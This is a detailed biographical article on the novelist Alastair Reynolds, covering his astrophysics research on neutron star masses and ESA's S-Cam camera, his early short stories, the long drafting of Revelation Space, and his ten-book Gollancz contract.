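# Alastair Reynolds: from astronomer at the European Space Agency to science-fiction novelist

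## Training and research as an astronomer, to 2004

Alastair Reynolds (born in Barry, South Wales, in 1966) is a science-fiction novelist who first worked as a research astronomer, mostly at the European Space Agency (ESA). SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair* dates his first published story to 1990 and his first novel, *Revelation Space*, to 2000. That novel began the series that made his name. He writes in two overlapping branches of the genre, hard science fiction, which tries to keep its science consistent with what is known, and space opera, which is large-scale adventure set in space, often across many worlds and centuries. They are awkward to combine because a plot spanning many stars is much easier to write with faster-than-light ships, which known physics rules out. MNSTF's *Alastair Reynolds*, a profile by the Minnesota fan society, highlights that even the fastest ships in the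 Revelation Space books travel slower than light. Reynolds uses the term "hard" more loosely. In Physics World's *Once a physicist*, a 2007 interview, he applied it to any story in which science plays a strong part, "even if it's wildly speculative".

### School and Newcastle

Reynolds was reading science fiction before he thought of science as a career. In the mid-1970s he read *Speed & Power*, a short-lived magazine for boys that carried a story or an instalment by Arthur C. Clarke in every issue. On his website he recalls assuming that Clarke wrote these stories for the magazine, though most were already old, and he names the serial *A Meeting with Medusa* as a profound influence. Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* made him think of science as a career. He told Physics World that he saw it in the early 1980s, when he had also started reading the popular science books of Clarke and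 Isaac Asimov. He got a telescope for Christmas in 1982, and he told Publishers Weekly in 2012 that he and two friends at school arranged to study astronomy by themselves.

Reynolds's good subjects at school were writing and drawing, and his teachers expected him to go into something like graphic design. In his mid-teens he decided to be a scientist instead, although he had, in his own words, "no natural aptitude for mathematics", and he describes dragging himself up to the minimum that a physics degree demanded. He also wanted to write. He had noticed that several authors he enjoyed, including Clarke, Gregory Benford and Joe Haldeman, had worked as scientists or studied physics and astronomy, and this made him take his own studies more seriously.

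Reynolds graduated in astronomy and astrophysics from Newcastle University in 1988. By then he was sending stories to magazines, but he thought of writing as a sideline. He had never met a professional writer, but he now knew enough scientists to see what a scientific career looked like.

### The doctorate: weighing neutron stars

He moved to the University of St Andrews in Scotland for a three-year doctorate on massive X-ray binaries, supervised by the astronomer Ron Hilditch. An X-ray binary is a bright X-ray source in which a normal star and a neutron star or black hole orbit each other. In the massive kind, the normal star is many times heavier than the Sun. A neutron star is the core that a massive star leaves behind when it explodes, and its matter can be five to ten times denser than an atomic nucleus. Theories of such matter differ on how heavy a neutron star can get before it collapses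 into a black hole, so every reliable mass measurement tests them.

Reynolds's thesis, *A spectroscopic study of high mass X-ray binaries*, presented observations of four systems made between February 1989 and August 1991. Two of them, SMC X-1 and QV Nor (the visible star of the X-ray source 4U 1538-52), yielded precise masses. The published timetable of Cen X-3's orbit was inaccurate, so he had few observations from the moments that matter most, when the star moves fastest towards or away from the Earth. For the fourth, X Persei, he had 130 velocity measurements spanning more than two years but found no regular orbital motion.

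SMC X-1 illustrates how astronomers weigh a neutron star. It lies about 200,000 light-years away in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, and consists of a neutron star and a blue supergiant, Sk 160, that orbit each other every 3.892 days. Reynolds published his result with Hilditch, S. A. Bell and Graham Hill in *Optical spectroscopy of the massive X-ray binary SMC X-1/Sk 160* (1993). The calculation below uses their speed for the supergiant and takes the other quantities from *The mass of the neutron star in SMC X-1* (2005), by Val Baker, Norton and Quaintrell.

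1. The supergiant's speed comes from its spectrum. Gas in the star absorbs light at fixed wavelengths, and the resulting dark lines shift towards the blue as the star approaches and towards the red as it recedes. The shift obeys $\Delta\lambda/\lambda = v/c$, where $v$ is the speed along the line of sight and $c$ the speed of light. Reynolds and his co-authors arrived at a peak orbital speed of $K_s = 27.5$ km/s, which moves a helium line at 439 nanometres by a mere 0.04 nanometres.
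2. The neutron star's speed comes from its X-ray pulses, one every 0.7 seconds or so. Depending on where it is in its orbit, they reach the Earth up to 53.5 seconds early or late, so the orbit has an apparent radius of 53.5 light-seconds. To get round a circle of that size in 3.892 days the neutron star must travel at $K_n = 299.6$ km/s.
3. Both stars circle the same balance point in the same time, and the lighter one moves faster in exact proportion. The supergiant is therefore $299.6/27.5 = 10.9$ times as heavy as the neutron star.
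4. Kepler's third law gives the two masses together:

$$M_s + M_n = \frac{P\,(K_s+K_n)^3}{2\pi G \sin^3 i}$$

Here $P$ is the orbital period (336,270 seconds), $G$ is the gravitational constant, and $i$ is the tilt of the orbit, where 90° is edge-on. The total mass, before correcting for tilt, is 14.1 times that of the Sun.

5. The tilt comes from the eclipses. The supergiant hides the neutron star for 0.61 days in each orbit. If it also fills its Roche lobe, the region inside which its own gravity can hold on to its gas, then the length of the eclipse fixes the angle, which Val Baker and colleagues put at 65.3°. Since $\sin^3 65.3° = 0.75$, the total rises to 18.8 solar masses, and dividing it in the ratio from step 3 gives 17.2 for the supergiant and 1.58 for the neutron star.

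The published values were 17.2 ± 0.6 and 1.61 ± 0.1. A small difference is expected because the tilt used here comes from a later set of velocities. An exactly edge-on orbit would lower the neutron star's mass to 1.19, so the result depends a good deal on the assumed size of the supergiant.

The 27.5 km/s is a corrected figure. *On the masses of neutron stars* (van Kerkwijk, van Paradijs and Zuiderwijk, 1995) gives the value from the lines as measured as 23.0 km/s. X-rays from the neutron star heat the side of the supergiant that faces it, making that side brighter than the rest. The balance point of the system lies inside the supergiant, between the star's centre and the heated face, so the two move in opposite directions. The extra light from the heated face therefore makes the star appear to move too slowly. Reynolds and his co-authors corrected for this with a program of Hill's that divides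 the visible disc into patches and averages their velocities, weighted by brightness. Val Baker and colleagues credit them with being the first to allow for the heating in this system. The correction makes a large difference to the neutron star's calculated mass, which would be 1.29 solar masses with 23.0 km/s in step 1 and the same tilt.

Van Kerkwijk and two colleagues did not trust the correction. Gas falling towards the neutron star almost certainly forms a disc around it, and the disc would shade part of the supergiant. Reynolds and his co-authors had pointed out this weakness themselves. Van Kerkwijk's group went back to 23 km/s and widened the error to 3 km/s. They also thought the quoted error for 4U 1538-52 was too small. The spectra came from only a few nights, and if the star's surface was pulsating, all the spectra from one night would share the same disturbance. The true error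 could then be more than double the stated one.

In *A New Mass Estimate for Hercules X-1* (1997), Reynolds and colleagues applied heating corrections to that binary and estimated the mass of its neutron star at 1.5 ± 0.3 solar masses. They calculated the correction with and without a disc, and the results agreed well. Val Baker and colleagues took this agreement as grounds for ignoring the disc in SMC X-1, where the supergiant is much larger and the disc's shadow should matter less.

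The mass itself has proved less reliable. Val Baker's team applied the same correction to new spectra, compared the results with Reynolds's original velocities, and found a slower supergiant. They suggested that his observations covered too little of the orbit and that he had assumed too strong an X-ray source. In *Determination of the mass of the neutron star in SMC X-1*, Van der Meer, Kaper and colleagues (2007) objected that the X-ray assumption could not explain why the speeds differed even before correction, which makes the limited coverage the more likely cause. They had sharper spectra from the Very Large Telescope in Chile and relied on lines that showed no sign of distortion.

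| Study | Supergiant's speed (km/s) | Neutron star (solar masses) |
|---|---|---|
| *Optical spectroscopy of the massive X-ray binary SMC X-1/Sk 160* | 27.5 ± 1.9 | 1.61 ± 0.1 |
| van Kerkwijk and colleagues | 23 ± 3 | 1.17 (95% range 0.85 to 1.53) |
| Val Baker and colleagues | 21.8 ± 1.8 | 0.91 ± 0.08 to 1.21 ± 0.10, depending on tilt |
| van der Meer and colleagues | 20.2 ± 1.1 | 1.06 (+0.11, −0.10) |

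In his thesis, Reynolds considered it a marked improvement that the masses of both neutron stars fell within the range allowed by theory, since earlier studies had put them well outside it. A value of 1.06 solar masses puts SMC X-1 back near the bottom of that range, because a supernova should not leave a neutron star much below one solar mass. Heating of the companion star is still a concern in measuring the mass. Masafumi Niwano of the National Astronomical Observatory of Japan (NAOJ) led a new analysis of satellite data on SMC X-1 because, NAOJ said in 2026, X-rays falling on the companion may bias the usual measurement.

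### Posts in the Netherlands

The last observations in the thesis date from August 1991, and Reynolds moved to the Netherlands later that year, so he must have finished writing in a hurry. He first worked as a research fellow at ESA, whose research and technology centre, ESTEC, is at Noordwijk. He liked the rule there that office doors carried names without academic titles. After three years he moved to Utrecht University, where he spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher (roughly 1994 to 1996, counting from 1991). He then returned to ESA as a contract researcher until 2004, when he left to write full time.

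Published figures for his time at ESA do not quite match this. SF Encyclopedia lists him at ESTEC from 1991 to 2004, which is thirteen years including his time at Utrecht, or about eleven without it. Waters's BBC News article *Science fiction 'thrives in hi-tech world'* (2007) gives twelve. Sixteen years would fit only his residence in the Netherlands, which he left in 2007.

Reynolds continued to work on binaries through the 1990s. In 1999 he was second author on a paper, led by T. D. C. Ash, about Cen X-3, a system he had not succeeded with in his thesis. As van der Meer and colleagues recount, two sets of spectra from the Anglo-Australian Telescope gave very different speeds for the star, and the team discarded the first set before estimating the neutron star's mass at 1.21 ± 0.21 solar masses. When Publishers Weekly asked which achievement of those years made him proudest, Reynolds answered,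 "Lots of little achievements, no one big thing."

### S-Cam

His last project at ESA was S-Cam, an ESTEC camera that recorded the arrival time and energy of each photon. Waters reports that he spent five years on it, which would mean that he joined in about 1999. The group had just taken a first version to the William Herschel Telescope on La Palma, in the Canary Islands. *Optical STJ Observations of the Crab Pulsar* (Perryman, Favata and colleagues, 1999) describes that run, and Reynolds is not among its five authors. Many of the 36 pixels were unstable, and the team could use only six. The camera could distinguish colours about 100 nanometres apart in wavelength. Reynolds later talked to Waters about watching a pulsar's colours vary from one millisecond to the next, but in the 1999 data the colour did not change significantly over the pulse.

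He co-authored papers from the improved version, S-Cam2, which could measure wavelength to within about 60 nanometres in green light. *Analysis of astronomical data from optical superconducting tunnel junctions* (de Bruijne, Reynolds and colleagues, 2001) gives the fullest description of how it worked. In an ordinary astronomical camera's silicon chip, a photon of visible light typically frees one electron whatever its colour, so the chip needs filters to tell red from blue. Each S-Cam2 pixel was a superconducting tunnel junction, made of two layers of the metal tantalum separated by a thin insulator and kept at 0.32 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, tantalum is a superconductor and its electrons travel in pairs. Breaking a pair takes a few thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with about one electronvolt to free an electron in silicon. A green photon carries about 2.5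 electronvolts, enough to release a large number of electrons, and a bluer photon releases proportionally more. The size of the electrical pulse therefore shows the photon's colour, and its timing shows when the photon arrived, to within about 5 microseconds.

The camera produced a list of photons, with the time, energy, row and column of each, so astronomers could decide afterwards how finely to divide the data. The team calibrated the camera with a red lamp. When two of the lamp's photons struck a pixel within a few microseconds of each other, the camera registered them as a single photon of twice the energy, which gave the team a second known point on each pixel's energy scale.

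The camera had considerable drawbacks. Its 6×6 array covered a patch of sky about 4 arcseconds wide, roughly 1/450 of the width of the full Moon, and only a few per cent of the incoming light got through the telescope and optics to be counted. ESA (2002) nonetheless announced a camera "poised to revolutionise" astronomical observing. Rando and colleagues more modestly called it a "technology demonstrator" in *S-Cam*, an article in ESA's own bulletin.

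The camera suited cataclysmic variables, which are close pairs of stars that vary in brightness and in which a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a star like the Sun) draws matter from its companion. UZ For and HU Aqr are both of a strongly magnetic type, in which the white dwarf's field guides the stream of gas down to small bright spots on the surface. In both, the companion passes in front of the white dwarf about every two hours, and its edge covers the bright parts one after another. With a fast enough camera, astronomers can use the timing to work out where each part is.

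Perryman, Cropper and colleagues (2001), in *High-Speed Energy-Resolved STJ Photometry of the Eclipsing Binary UZ For*, analysed three eclipses from December 1999. In the first, the light fell in two sharp steps 26 seconds apart and came back about seven minutes later in two steps 38 seconds apart. Each step was a spot disappearing behind the companion's edge or reappearing, and the team used the four times to locate two small spots near the white dwarf's poles. The spots had much the same colour, which was odd because only one of them was known to emit X-rays. The team favoured the explanation that gas strikes the surface directly at the other spot, without the shock front that normally heats it on the way down.

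The HU Aqr run in October 2000 went less smoothly because the system was so bright that its photons overwhelmed the data recorder, and the observers lost the absolute timing of the first three eclipses. For the fourth, they used a filter that cut the light tenfold but made the signal noisier. Bridge, Cropper and colleagues (2002), in *STJ Observations of the Eclipsing Polar HU Aqr*, still found that the stream of gas contributed as much light as the spot where it landed. In two successive eclipses, the spot reappeared at the same point in the orbit, but the stream took nearly 40 seconds longer to vanish in the second. They concluded that the place where the magnetic field captures the gas had shifted within a single orbit, and that the heating there was unstable.

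Reynolds is the last of seven authors on the UZ For paper and the last of nine on the HU Aqr paper. Both papers list the ESTEC staff alphabetically after Perryman, so his position does not indicate how much of the work he did.

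## From magazine stories to a first novel, 1986 to 2000

Reynolds had finished two novels before he sold any fiction. He wrote both by hand in his teens and intends never to publish them. He recalls in *formative years*, a page on his website, that he started *Union World* in 1979, when he was about 13, and took nearly three years and many rewrites to finish it. *Star Wars* and *Battlestar Galactica* influenced it at first, but by the end it owed more to Known Space, a future history by the American writer Larry Niven. The sequel, *Dominant Species*, followed in 1984. He thought it was a much better book, and he added mock documents in the style of Joe Haldeman's novel *Mindbridge*.

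By the time Reynolds finished the sequel, he no longer believed in its universe. The two novels had hyperdrives, force fields and tractor beams, which he called "the stock furniture of science fiction" in an interview published by Lightspeed magazine in 2012. While writing the second, he had begun to read more hard science fiction, by writers such as Gregory Benford and Robert Forward. He decided that his next book would have no faster-than-light travel and no "cosy aliens" with technology much like our own. He told the trade magazine Locus in 2003 that he had never questioned the existence of other intelligent life until he read Benford. A few place names, character names and bits of technology from the teenage books later appeared in his published ones.

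### Getting into Interzone

Reynolds was about 16 when he decided to become a published writer. His first earnings were a small cash prize from a regional schools magazine. In 1986, as a student, he began sending stories to Interzone, then the main British magazine for short science fiction. He also read it closely, and in SFX's *happy birthday interzone*, a piece for Interzone's 25th anniversary, he credits the magazine with introducing him to the American writer Bruce Sterling.

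In *A snowflake, rejected*, Reynolds (2013) estimates that he submitted only five or six original stories between 1986 and 1989. He explains that he only had access to a typewriter during short breaks at home between university terms. He would finish a story, photocopy it, post it and go back to his studies. Interzone seldom took less than three or four months to turn a story down, and he saw no point in sending several at once.

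At the end of 1988 he sent in "A Snowflake of Nunivak". The magazine rejected this one too, but the rejection slip included comments from its editors. Lee Montgomery thought the story deserved "another look, and an encouraging letter", and Simon Ounsley found it "very promising". Reynolds rewrote it as "Nunivak Snowflakes", which Interzone bought in 1989 and printed in June 1990. The magazine soon accepted a second story, "Dilation Sleep", on condition that he revise it, and printed it that September. David Pringle, the third editor, told him that it was the better of the two and that it showed he might be able to write more than one type of story.

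Reynolds dates the acceptances to 1989, as does a comment under his post, evidently by Pringle. Reynolds believes that without that one encouraging rejection he might well have put fiction aside, because he felt he had already sent the magazine several of his best efforts and his doctorate was taking up more of his time.

### The gap from 1992 to 1995

Reynolds published two more stories in 1991 and 1992, both written while he was still a doctoral student. After he moved to the Netherlands in 1991, editors rejected the few stories he sent out, and he published nothing between 1992 and June 1995. Most of the dates below come from the Locus index of science fiction and from a list of Interzone stories that Reynolds took from an index by the novelist Greg Egan. Their dates match wherever they overlap.

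| Story | Where it appeared | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Nunivak Snowflakes" | Interzone 36 | June 1990 |
| "Dilation Sleep" | Interzone 39 | September 1990 |
| "Enola" | Interzone 54 | December 1991 |
| "Digital to Analogue" | *In Dreams* (anthology) | 1992 |
| "Byrd Land Six" | Interzone 96 | June 1995 |
| "Spirey and the Queen" | Interzone 108 | June 1996 |
| "A Spy in Europa" | Interzone 120 | June 1997 |
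| "On the Oodnadatta" | Interzone 128 | February 1998 |
| "Stroboscopic" | Interzone 134 | August 1998 |
| "Angels of Ashes" | Asimov's | July 1999 |
| "Galactic North" | Interzone 145 | July 1999 |
| "Viper" | Asimov's | December 1999 |

Reynolds counts "Byrd Land Six" as the start of a more serious phase of his writing, and his publication record supports this. He published four stories in the three years to 1992, none for about three years, then eight in the five years from 1995, with at least one every year. He first appeared in Asimov's, a leading American magazine, in 1999. Rejection only partly explains the gap before 1995, because he spent his evenings on a novel for much of that time and had little else to submit.

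Three of these stories, "Dilation Sleep", "A Spy in Europa" and "Galactic North", are set in the same future history as *Revelation Space*, so readers of Interzone could read about that setting ten years before the novel came out.

### Three attempts at one novel

The bibliographies show when Reynolds's work was published, but his own recollections are almost the only evidence of how he drafted the novel. The two fullest accounts, a note on his website titled *Revelation Space (2000)* and a 2025 interview with John Knych, agree on nearly everything.

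In 1986, at Newcastle, he began a novella for the Writers of the Future competition. The organisers had links to Scientology, but this did not bother him because he was a student and the prize, as he remembers it, was about $1,000. He believes the limit was around 17,000 words. His story passed that length and was still far from finished, so he let it grow into a novel instead of cutting it, then abandoned it in 1987 or 1988. It already had a dead alien race, archaeologists in space, a computer made from a neutron star, and no faster-than-light travel. He began measuring the masses of real neutron stars for his doctorate at least two years after he first wrote about one.

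Reynolds made his second attempt at the novel in St Andrews, on a word processor at the university observatory that could hold about one chapter at a time. He saved the chapters on floppy disks, which he still owns. He was still typing his short stories on a manual typewriter. At a publishing party in London, the editor of Interzone introduced him to a book editor. His website dates the party to 1990, but he told Knych it might have been in 1989. The book editor asked for sample chapters, and when he said the novel wasn't ready, she told him to send them anyway. He sent three chapters and a synopsis, and she replied with a friendly rejection, saying he had potential but was not there yet. Reynolds thought she was probably right. Around the same time, the astronomy department moved to another building, so he could no longer use the word processor easily, and he stopped work on this version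 as well.

He took about a year to settle in the Netherlands, where he had his first proper job, was taking Dutch and driving lessons, and was cooking for himself for the first time. In the autumn of 1992 he started the novel again from a blank page, refusing to look at either earlier version. He had no computer at home, so he went back to the manual typewriter. He came to see this as an advantage, because he could not open the old files. He finished the draft early in 1994, after about 18 months of evenings, one day before he left for an observing trip to Australia.

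A few friends read the typescript of the novel, but Reynolds could tell that it still needed work. He lost interest and mostly set it aside, tinkering with other projects. He took it up again at the start of 1997, when he was out of work between research contracts. Working from a scanned copy of the typescript on an early Apple Macintosh, he tightened the text, again prepared sample chapters and a synopsis, and sent them to Gollancz.

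### Why nothing outruns light

Reynolds has described the novel as an attempt to fill a gap. In the 1980s he was excited by cyberpunk, the near-future fiction of William Gibson and others about computer networks, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. He also loved the galactic-scale fiction he had grown up reading in Asimov, and new books such as Iain M. Banks's *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* and David Zindell's *Neverness* persuaded him that space opera still had potential. But he told Knych that he saw little crossover between the two, and that nobody seemed to be writing space opera without faster-than-light travel. He wanted to read such a book and didn't know of one.

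This makes the origin of the novel sound more deliberate than it was, and Reynolds says he had no clear strategy. He had decided against faster-than-light travel in about 1984, and the 1986 novella already followed that rule, but he didn't read *Hyperion* until about 1990. The gap better explains why he returned to the book in 1992 than how he first had the idea. He also acknowledged in 2014, to the British review site Geek Chocolate, that a handful of hard science-fiction writers were already avoiding faster-than-light travel, though not, to his knowledge, in space opera.

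His main reason for the rule was that it "makes everything bigger". In *Star Wars* a pilot can cross to another solar system in a lunch break, and the galaxy feels crowded but not large. If ships stay below the speed of light, a journey between stars costs the traveller years and costs everyone left behind a great deal more. Special relativity gives the difference:

$$t_{\text{ship}} = t_{\text{home}}\sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}}$$

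Here $v$ is the ship's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. Suppose someone travels to a star 50 light-years away and straight back at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down, 101 years pass at home and about 14 on the ship. The traveller comes back in early middle age to a world where everyone they knew is dead. Reynolds described a similar story to Lightspeed, about people who leave a planet and do not return for a century, as an example of what the rule makes possible.

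SF Encyclopedia observes that the characters of *Revelation Space* can spend a long time "hobbled by the constraints of Relativity" on the way to each meeting and to the end of the book. But it also credits Reynolds with combining cyberpunk and hard science fiction in one narrative, as he had set out to do. He does not avoid faster-than-light travel on principle. He told Geek Chocolate that his readers make more of the rule than he does, and that he would happily break it for a story that needed to.

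### The lift shaft

One scene in *Revelation Space* depends on accurate physics. Someone pushes a woman into the lift shaft that runs the length of a very long starship. She has seconds before she hits the bottom and saves herself by taking control of the ship's engines.

Her escape works because the ship has no gravity of its own. Its engines accelerate it steadily, and the crew feel the floors pressing up against their feet as weight. Once the woman has left the floor, nothing is pushing her any more. She keeps the speed the ship had at that moment, while the ship goes on accelerating and brings the bottom of the shaft towards her. Reynolds explains that she realises she is not falling but stationary with respect to the rest of the universe. (Strictly, she is moving at a constant velocity, since there is no absolute rest in physics.) She can avoid the impact because the ship, which is accelerating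 towards her, can change course.

Switching the engines off would not be enough. If the ship accelerates at $a$ and she has been in the air for $t$ seconds, then, ignoring air resistance, she has covered a distance $d$ along the shaft and is approaching the bottom at a speed $v$:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2, \qquad v = at$$

At an acceleration equal to the Earth's gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, she falls about 120 metres in five seconds and is then approaching the bottom at 49 metres per second, or 176 km/h. Turning off the engines would leave her speed unchanged, and the impact would still kill her, so she has to reverse the thrust. Reverse thrust of the same strength takes another five seconds and another 120 metres to stop her relative to the walls, so she must apply it before she is halfway down. The engines then have to stop at once, or she will start falling the other way.

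Reynolds took the idea from the equivalence principle, which he had learned about in school physics. In a small enough room without windows, no experiment can distinguish accelerating through space in a rocket from standing on a planet. He wanted the fall to show readers that frames of reference matter in this novel, and that it stays close to the physics of Newton and Einstein "rather than Star Trek physics". If the ship had made its gravity with some invented device, as ships on television do, reversing the engines would not have helped.

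### The two-year wait

Gollancz took two years to make an offer because a takeover was under way and its editors could not acquire new books. By the time they replied, at the start of 1999, Gollancz had become part of the larger Orion group. The editors wanted to talk about publishing the novel, though it still needed work, and asked whether Reynolds had written anything else. He had a second novel set in the same universe. As Reynolds remembers it, they became really interested at this point because they could see that he could write more than one book.

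Reynolds confirmed to Geek Chocolate that the second novel was *Chasm City*. His accounts differ on when he wrote it. He told Knych that in early 1999 he had described it as written "last summer", which would be 1998, but in *Chasm City (2001)*, another note on his website, he says he completed a draft in 1997. The note is probably more reliable because it gives the year explicitly. He also told Geek Chocolate that he already had a contract for the first book when he was asked about another, whereas in the 2025 version the question helped him get that contract.

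The delay helped him. It gave him time for other work, and Orion had experience with long novels. He thinks the old Gollancz would almost certainly have split *Revelation Space* into two books.

It also left him with two books to revise at once. *Chasm City* ran to about 100,000 words, which his publisher thought would look odd after such a long first novel. Reynolds spent hours of a two-week holiday working out how to enlarge it without padding. He left most of the existing text alone and set it inside a larger story. He remembers 1999, when he was struggling to finish the edits on one novel and deliver the other, as "an extremely tough year". His editor, Jo Fletcher, had scheduled *Revelation Space* for 2001, but Gollancz brought it forward to 2000.

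### His advice to physicists

In 2007 Reynolds told Physics World that physics students who wanted to write science fiction should write short stories and keep at it until they broke into the magazines, where editors and publishers look for new writers. He said that contacts from his early stories eventually led to his contract for novels. Some evidence supports this. His 1992 story appeared in a Gollancz anthology co-edited by the novelist Paul McAuley, who later helped to stir up interest in *Revelation Space*. But the editor at the London party had shown Reynolds that his contacts could not sell a novel that was not ready.

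He also urged physicists to make the most of their scientific literacy. Editors never see enough stories with strong science in them, he said, and will forgive minor weaknesses of plot, character and style if the ideas are fascinating enough. He added that writers still had to work on all three. He did not think they needed research-level physics. Most of his own ideas had come from popular articles on subjects far from his field, such as neuroscience and biology.

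When Reynolds started, writers usually published stories in magazines before moving on to novels. He says on his website that the market has changed considerably since then and that some writers now go straight to novels. He has kept writing short stories and still gets nervous when he submits one.

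## Leaving science and living by novels, from 2004

Reynolds had two jobs for about five years. In 1999 he joined the S-Cam project as a contractor and sold three novels. He recalled in *My life in science* (2011) that one was written, one was "sort of written" and the third was "no more than some vague intentions". Gollancz published *Revelation Space* in 2000, *Chasm City* in 2001, *Redemption Ark* in 2002 and *Absolution Gap* in 2003. He left ESA in 2004.

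### Why he left ESA

The reason he gives most often is lack of time. Writing had grown until it left him little time for anything else, and he was turning down invitations to write stories for anthologies, after dreaming of such invitations for most of the previous twenty years. "One had to go," he told Physics World in 2007. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Alastair Reynolds*, from March 2008, he said he thought a writer could hold down a day job, but not while producing a big book and short fiction every year. By that account, he could have stayed at ESA if he had been willing to write less.

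He had good reasons to stay. He enjoyed the work, and his colleagues, many of whom turned out to read science fiction, had supported his writing from the start. He was also unusually useful on S-Cam, an optical camera that behaved like an X-ray detector, because he had worked in both optical and X-ray astronomy and the team had to invent its data analysis largely from scratch. From 2000 he helped to replace the camera's 36-pixel detector with a 120-pixel one, which made its first observations in the summer of 2004, just after he left.

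He also doubted himself as a scientist. He told the Estonian magazine Reaktor, in an interview reposted on his blog (Reynolds, 2020), that he had realised early on that he lacked what a colleague called "the fire in the belly". He was as interested in genetics and neuroscience as in astronomy, but research meant concentrating on one tiny area. He disliked writing papers more than any other part of the job, and he was slow at it. At Utrecht in the mid-1990s he could spend months on a detail such as the size of an error bar, and he expected trouble unless he changed his plans or became "magically prolific overnight".

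These doubts probably made it easier to leave, but they don't explain why he left in 2004. He had got through a difficult period at Utrecht and then spent five years on a project he liked. In the interviews closest to his departure, he talks about time.

He told the French site ActuSF that the decision was easy in hindsight, although he was sad to give up science. He has mostly missed the company, including the morning banter around the coffee table and the satisfaction of working in a team, and he told SFFWorld that writing is "a very antisocial occupation". He also liked not knowing from week to week what he would be working on. He has kept informal ties with ESA. In *Me in a nutshell*, he says he has helped with publicity for its Rosetta comet mission and written fiction based on ESA workshops about life between now and 2060. He suspects that writing science fiction has given him more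 opportunities than being a paid scientist did.

Reynolds stayed in the Netherlands for three years after leaving ESA. By his own account he moved back to the UK in 2007, and he now lives in Wales, near his birthplace. The Revelation Space fan wiki dates the return to 2008, but his own date is more reliable, and his later trips to the Netherlands to sort out property may have caused the confusion. The press has also confused the move with his change of career. SFScope's June 2009 report, *Gollancz to pay Alastair Reynolds £1 million for ten books*, says he became a full-time writer "last year", but he had done so in 2004.

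### The £1 million contract

Gollancz, which had published all eight of Reynolds's novels so far, agreed to pay him £1 million for ten more, to be delivered over ten years. It was the biggest contract of his career. The Guardian broke the story, and Locus referred readers to it in a short notice, *£1 Million Deal for Reynolds*. Jo Fletcher, his editor, said the contract was also a signal to the rest of the industry "that we're taking him seriously".

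Divided equally, the money comes to £100,000 a book. Publishers pay such sums as advances. The author keeps the money but receives no royalties until the book has earned the advance back. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer, in *Congratulations, Alistair Reynolds!* (2009), worked out how such a contract usually pays. An agent typically takes 15 per cent, which would leave £85,000 a book before tax. The publisher pays in stages, with one sum on signing and three for each book, on delivery, hardback publication and paperback publication. Ten books make at least 31 payments. If equal, each would be about £32,000, or £27,000 after the agent's share.

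Sawyer congratulated Reynolds but was irritated by the coverage, because nobody had reported which rights Gollancz was buying. If the million covered only Britain and the open market (the countries where British and American editions compete), it was a huge sum. If it covered the whole English-speaking world, Reynolds would get no separate American advance. Ace had published his books in the United States until then. Translation rights would matter even more, since Sawyer himself earned at least as much from foreign-language editions as from English ones. Nobody had reported whether the deal included ebooks, audiobooks or film either.

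They also left out whether each book had its own advance or all ten shared one. Suppose five of the books earned £120,000 each in royalties and the other five £80,000. With separate advances of £100,000, Reynolds would receive another £20,000 for each of the five better sellers, or £100,000 in all. With a single advance of £1 million, he would receive nothing more, because the ten books' combined royalties would only equal the advance.

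The missing details also make it hard to say how unusual the deal was. The editor and writer Maxim Jakubowski called it the biggest science-fiction deal in Britain for at least a decade. Sawyer thought this might be true if only British rights were counted. He believed that Kevin J. Anderson and Brian Herbert had received $5 million for their latest three *Dune* novels, about as much for each book as Reynolds got for all ten of his.

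Reynolds has not said which rights he sold, but he told Reaktor that "it was never really a million pounds". The figure included bonuses for sales targets he did not reach, so he received less than the maximum of £100,000 a book. He said he knew when he signed that the deal was not really worth a million, and that the round number was more about the publicity it would attract.

He valued the contract mainly for its security. With a three-book deal, he told Ward in *Scientist Turned Successful SciFi Author Alastair Reynolds*, a writer has hardly started before wondering whether there will be another. He would never have attempted a trilogy under such a deal, because it would have used up the whole contract. With ten books, he could give three to one story and still have seven left. He had already mapped out the three when the deal was announced, and they became *Poseidon's Children*, the first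 trilogy he had planned as one from the start. Otherwise he played down the contract's effect on his working life, since he had been writing at nearly the pace it required for a decade and had no shortage of ideas.

### Ten books in nearly fifteen years

The first of the ten was due in October 2010, according to SFBook's *Alistair Reynolds signs £1 million book deal*. *Terminal World*, which Gollancz already had on its schedule, was not one of them. His literary agency, United Agents, names *Machine Vendetta* as the last. His solo novels for Gollancz between those two points are these:

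| Novel | Year |
|---|---|
| *Blue Remembered Earth* | 2012 |
| *On the Steel Breeze* | 2013 |
| *Poseidon's Wake* | 2015 |
| *Revenger* | 2016 |
| *Elysium Fire* | 2018 |
| *Shadow Captain* | 2019 |
| *Bone Silence* | 2020 |
| *Inhibitor Phase* | 2021 |
| *Eversion* | 2022 |
| *Machine Vendetta* | 2024 |

There are ten books, and their order fits what he told Reaktor. *Bone Silence* was then being edited, and he said he was on the eighth book and still had to write the ninth and tenth from scratch. The agency's page dates the deal to early 2010, but Locus, SFScope and Sawyer all wrote about it in June 2009. The dates might differ because the contract was signed months after the terms were agreed.

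If one book had come out each October from 2010, the tenth would have appeared in 2019. The first was more than a year late, and no book from the contract appeared in 2014, 2017 or 2023. Reynolds (2022) wrote in November 2022 that he had delivered *Machine Vendetta* the week before, so writing the ten books took over thirteen years from the announcement, and publishing them took nearly fifteen.

Some of the delay was outside his control. Personal circumstances cost him about a year's work at the start. Then his editor left for another publisher, and he took a few years to build a solid working relationship with a new one. The publisher had to recalculate the payments and spread them over a longer period, which reduced his yearly income from the contract. Over fifteen years, the full million less 15 per cent comes to only about £57,000 a year before tax.

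He blamed himself for the rest, because he had sometimes taken on too much other work. During the contract he wrote a *Doctor Who* novel, *Harvest of Time* (2013), and collaborated with Stephen Baxter on *The Medusa Chronicles* (2016), neither of which counted towards the ten. He also wrote film treatments, many short stories and two long novellas, *Slow Bullets* and *Permafrost*, that he could easily have expanded into novels. He cut *Slow Bullets* down to avoid the awkwardness of writing a novel for a rival publisher. He had left ESA partly so that he could accept invitations, but by 2020 he was cutting back on them again, at least until he had finished the ten books.

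When a reader asked in 2022 whether the deal had been worthwhile, Reynolds called it "mostly a positive" and again mentioned stability and freedom from worry. He said he couldn't speak for the publisher and didn't think anyone involved in the original deal still worked there. He planned to stay with Gollancz.

### Notes, drafts and false starts

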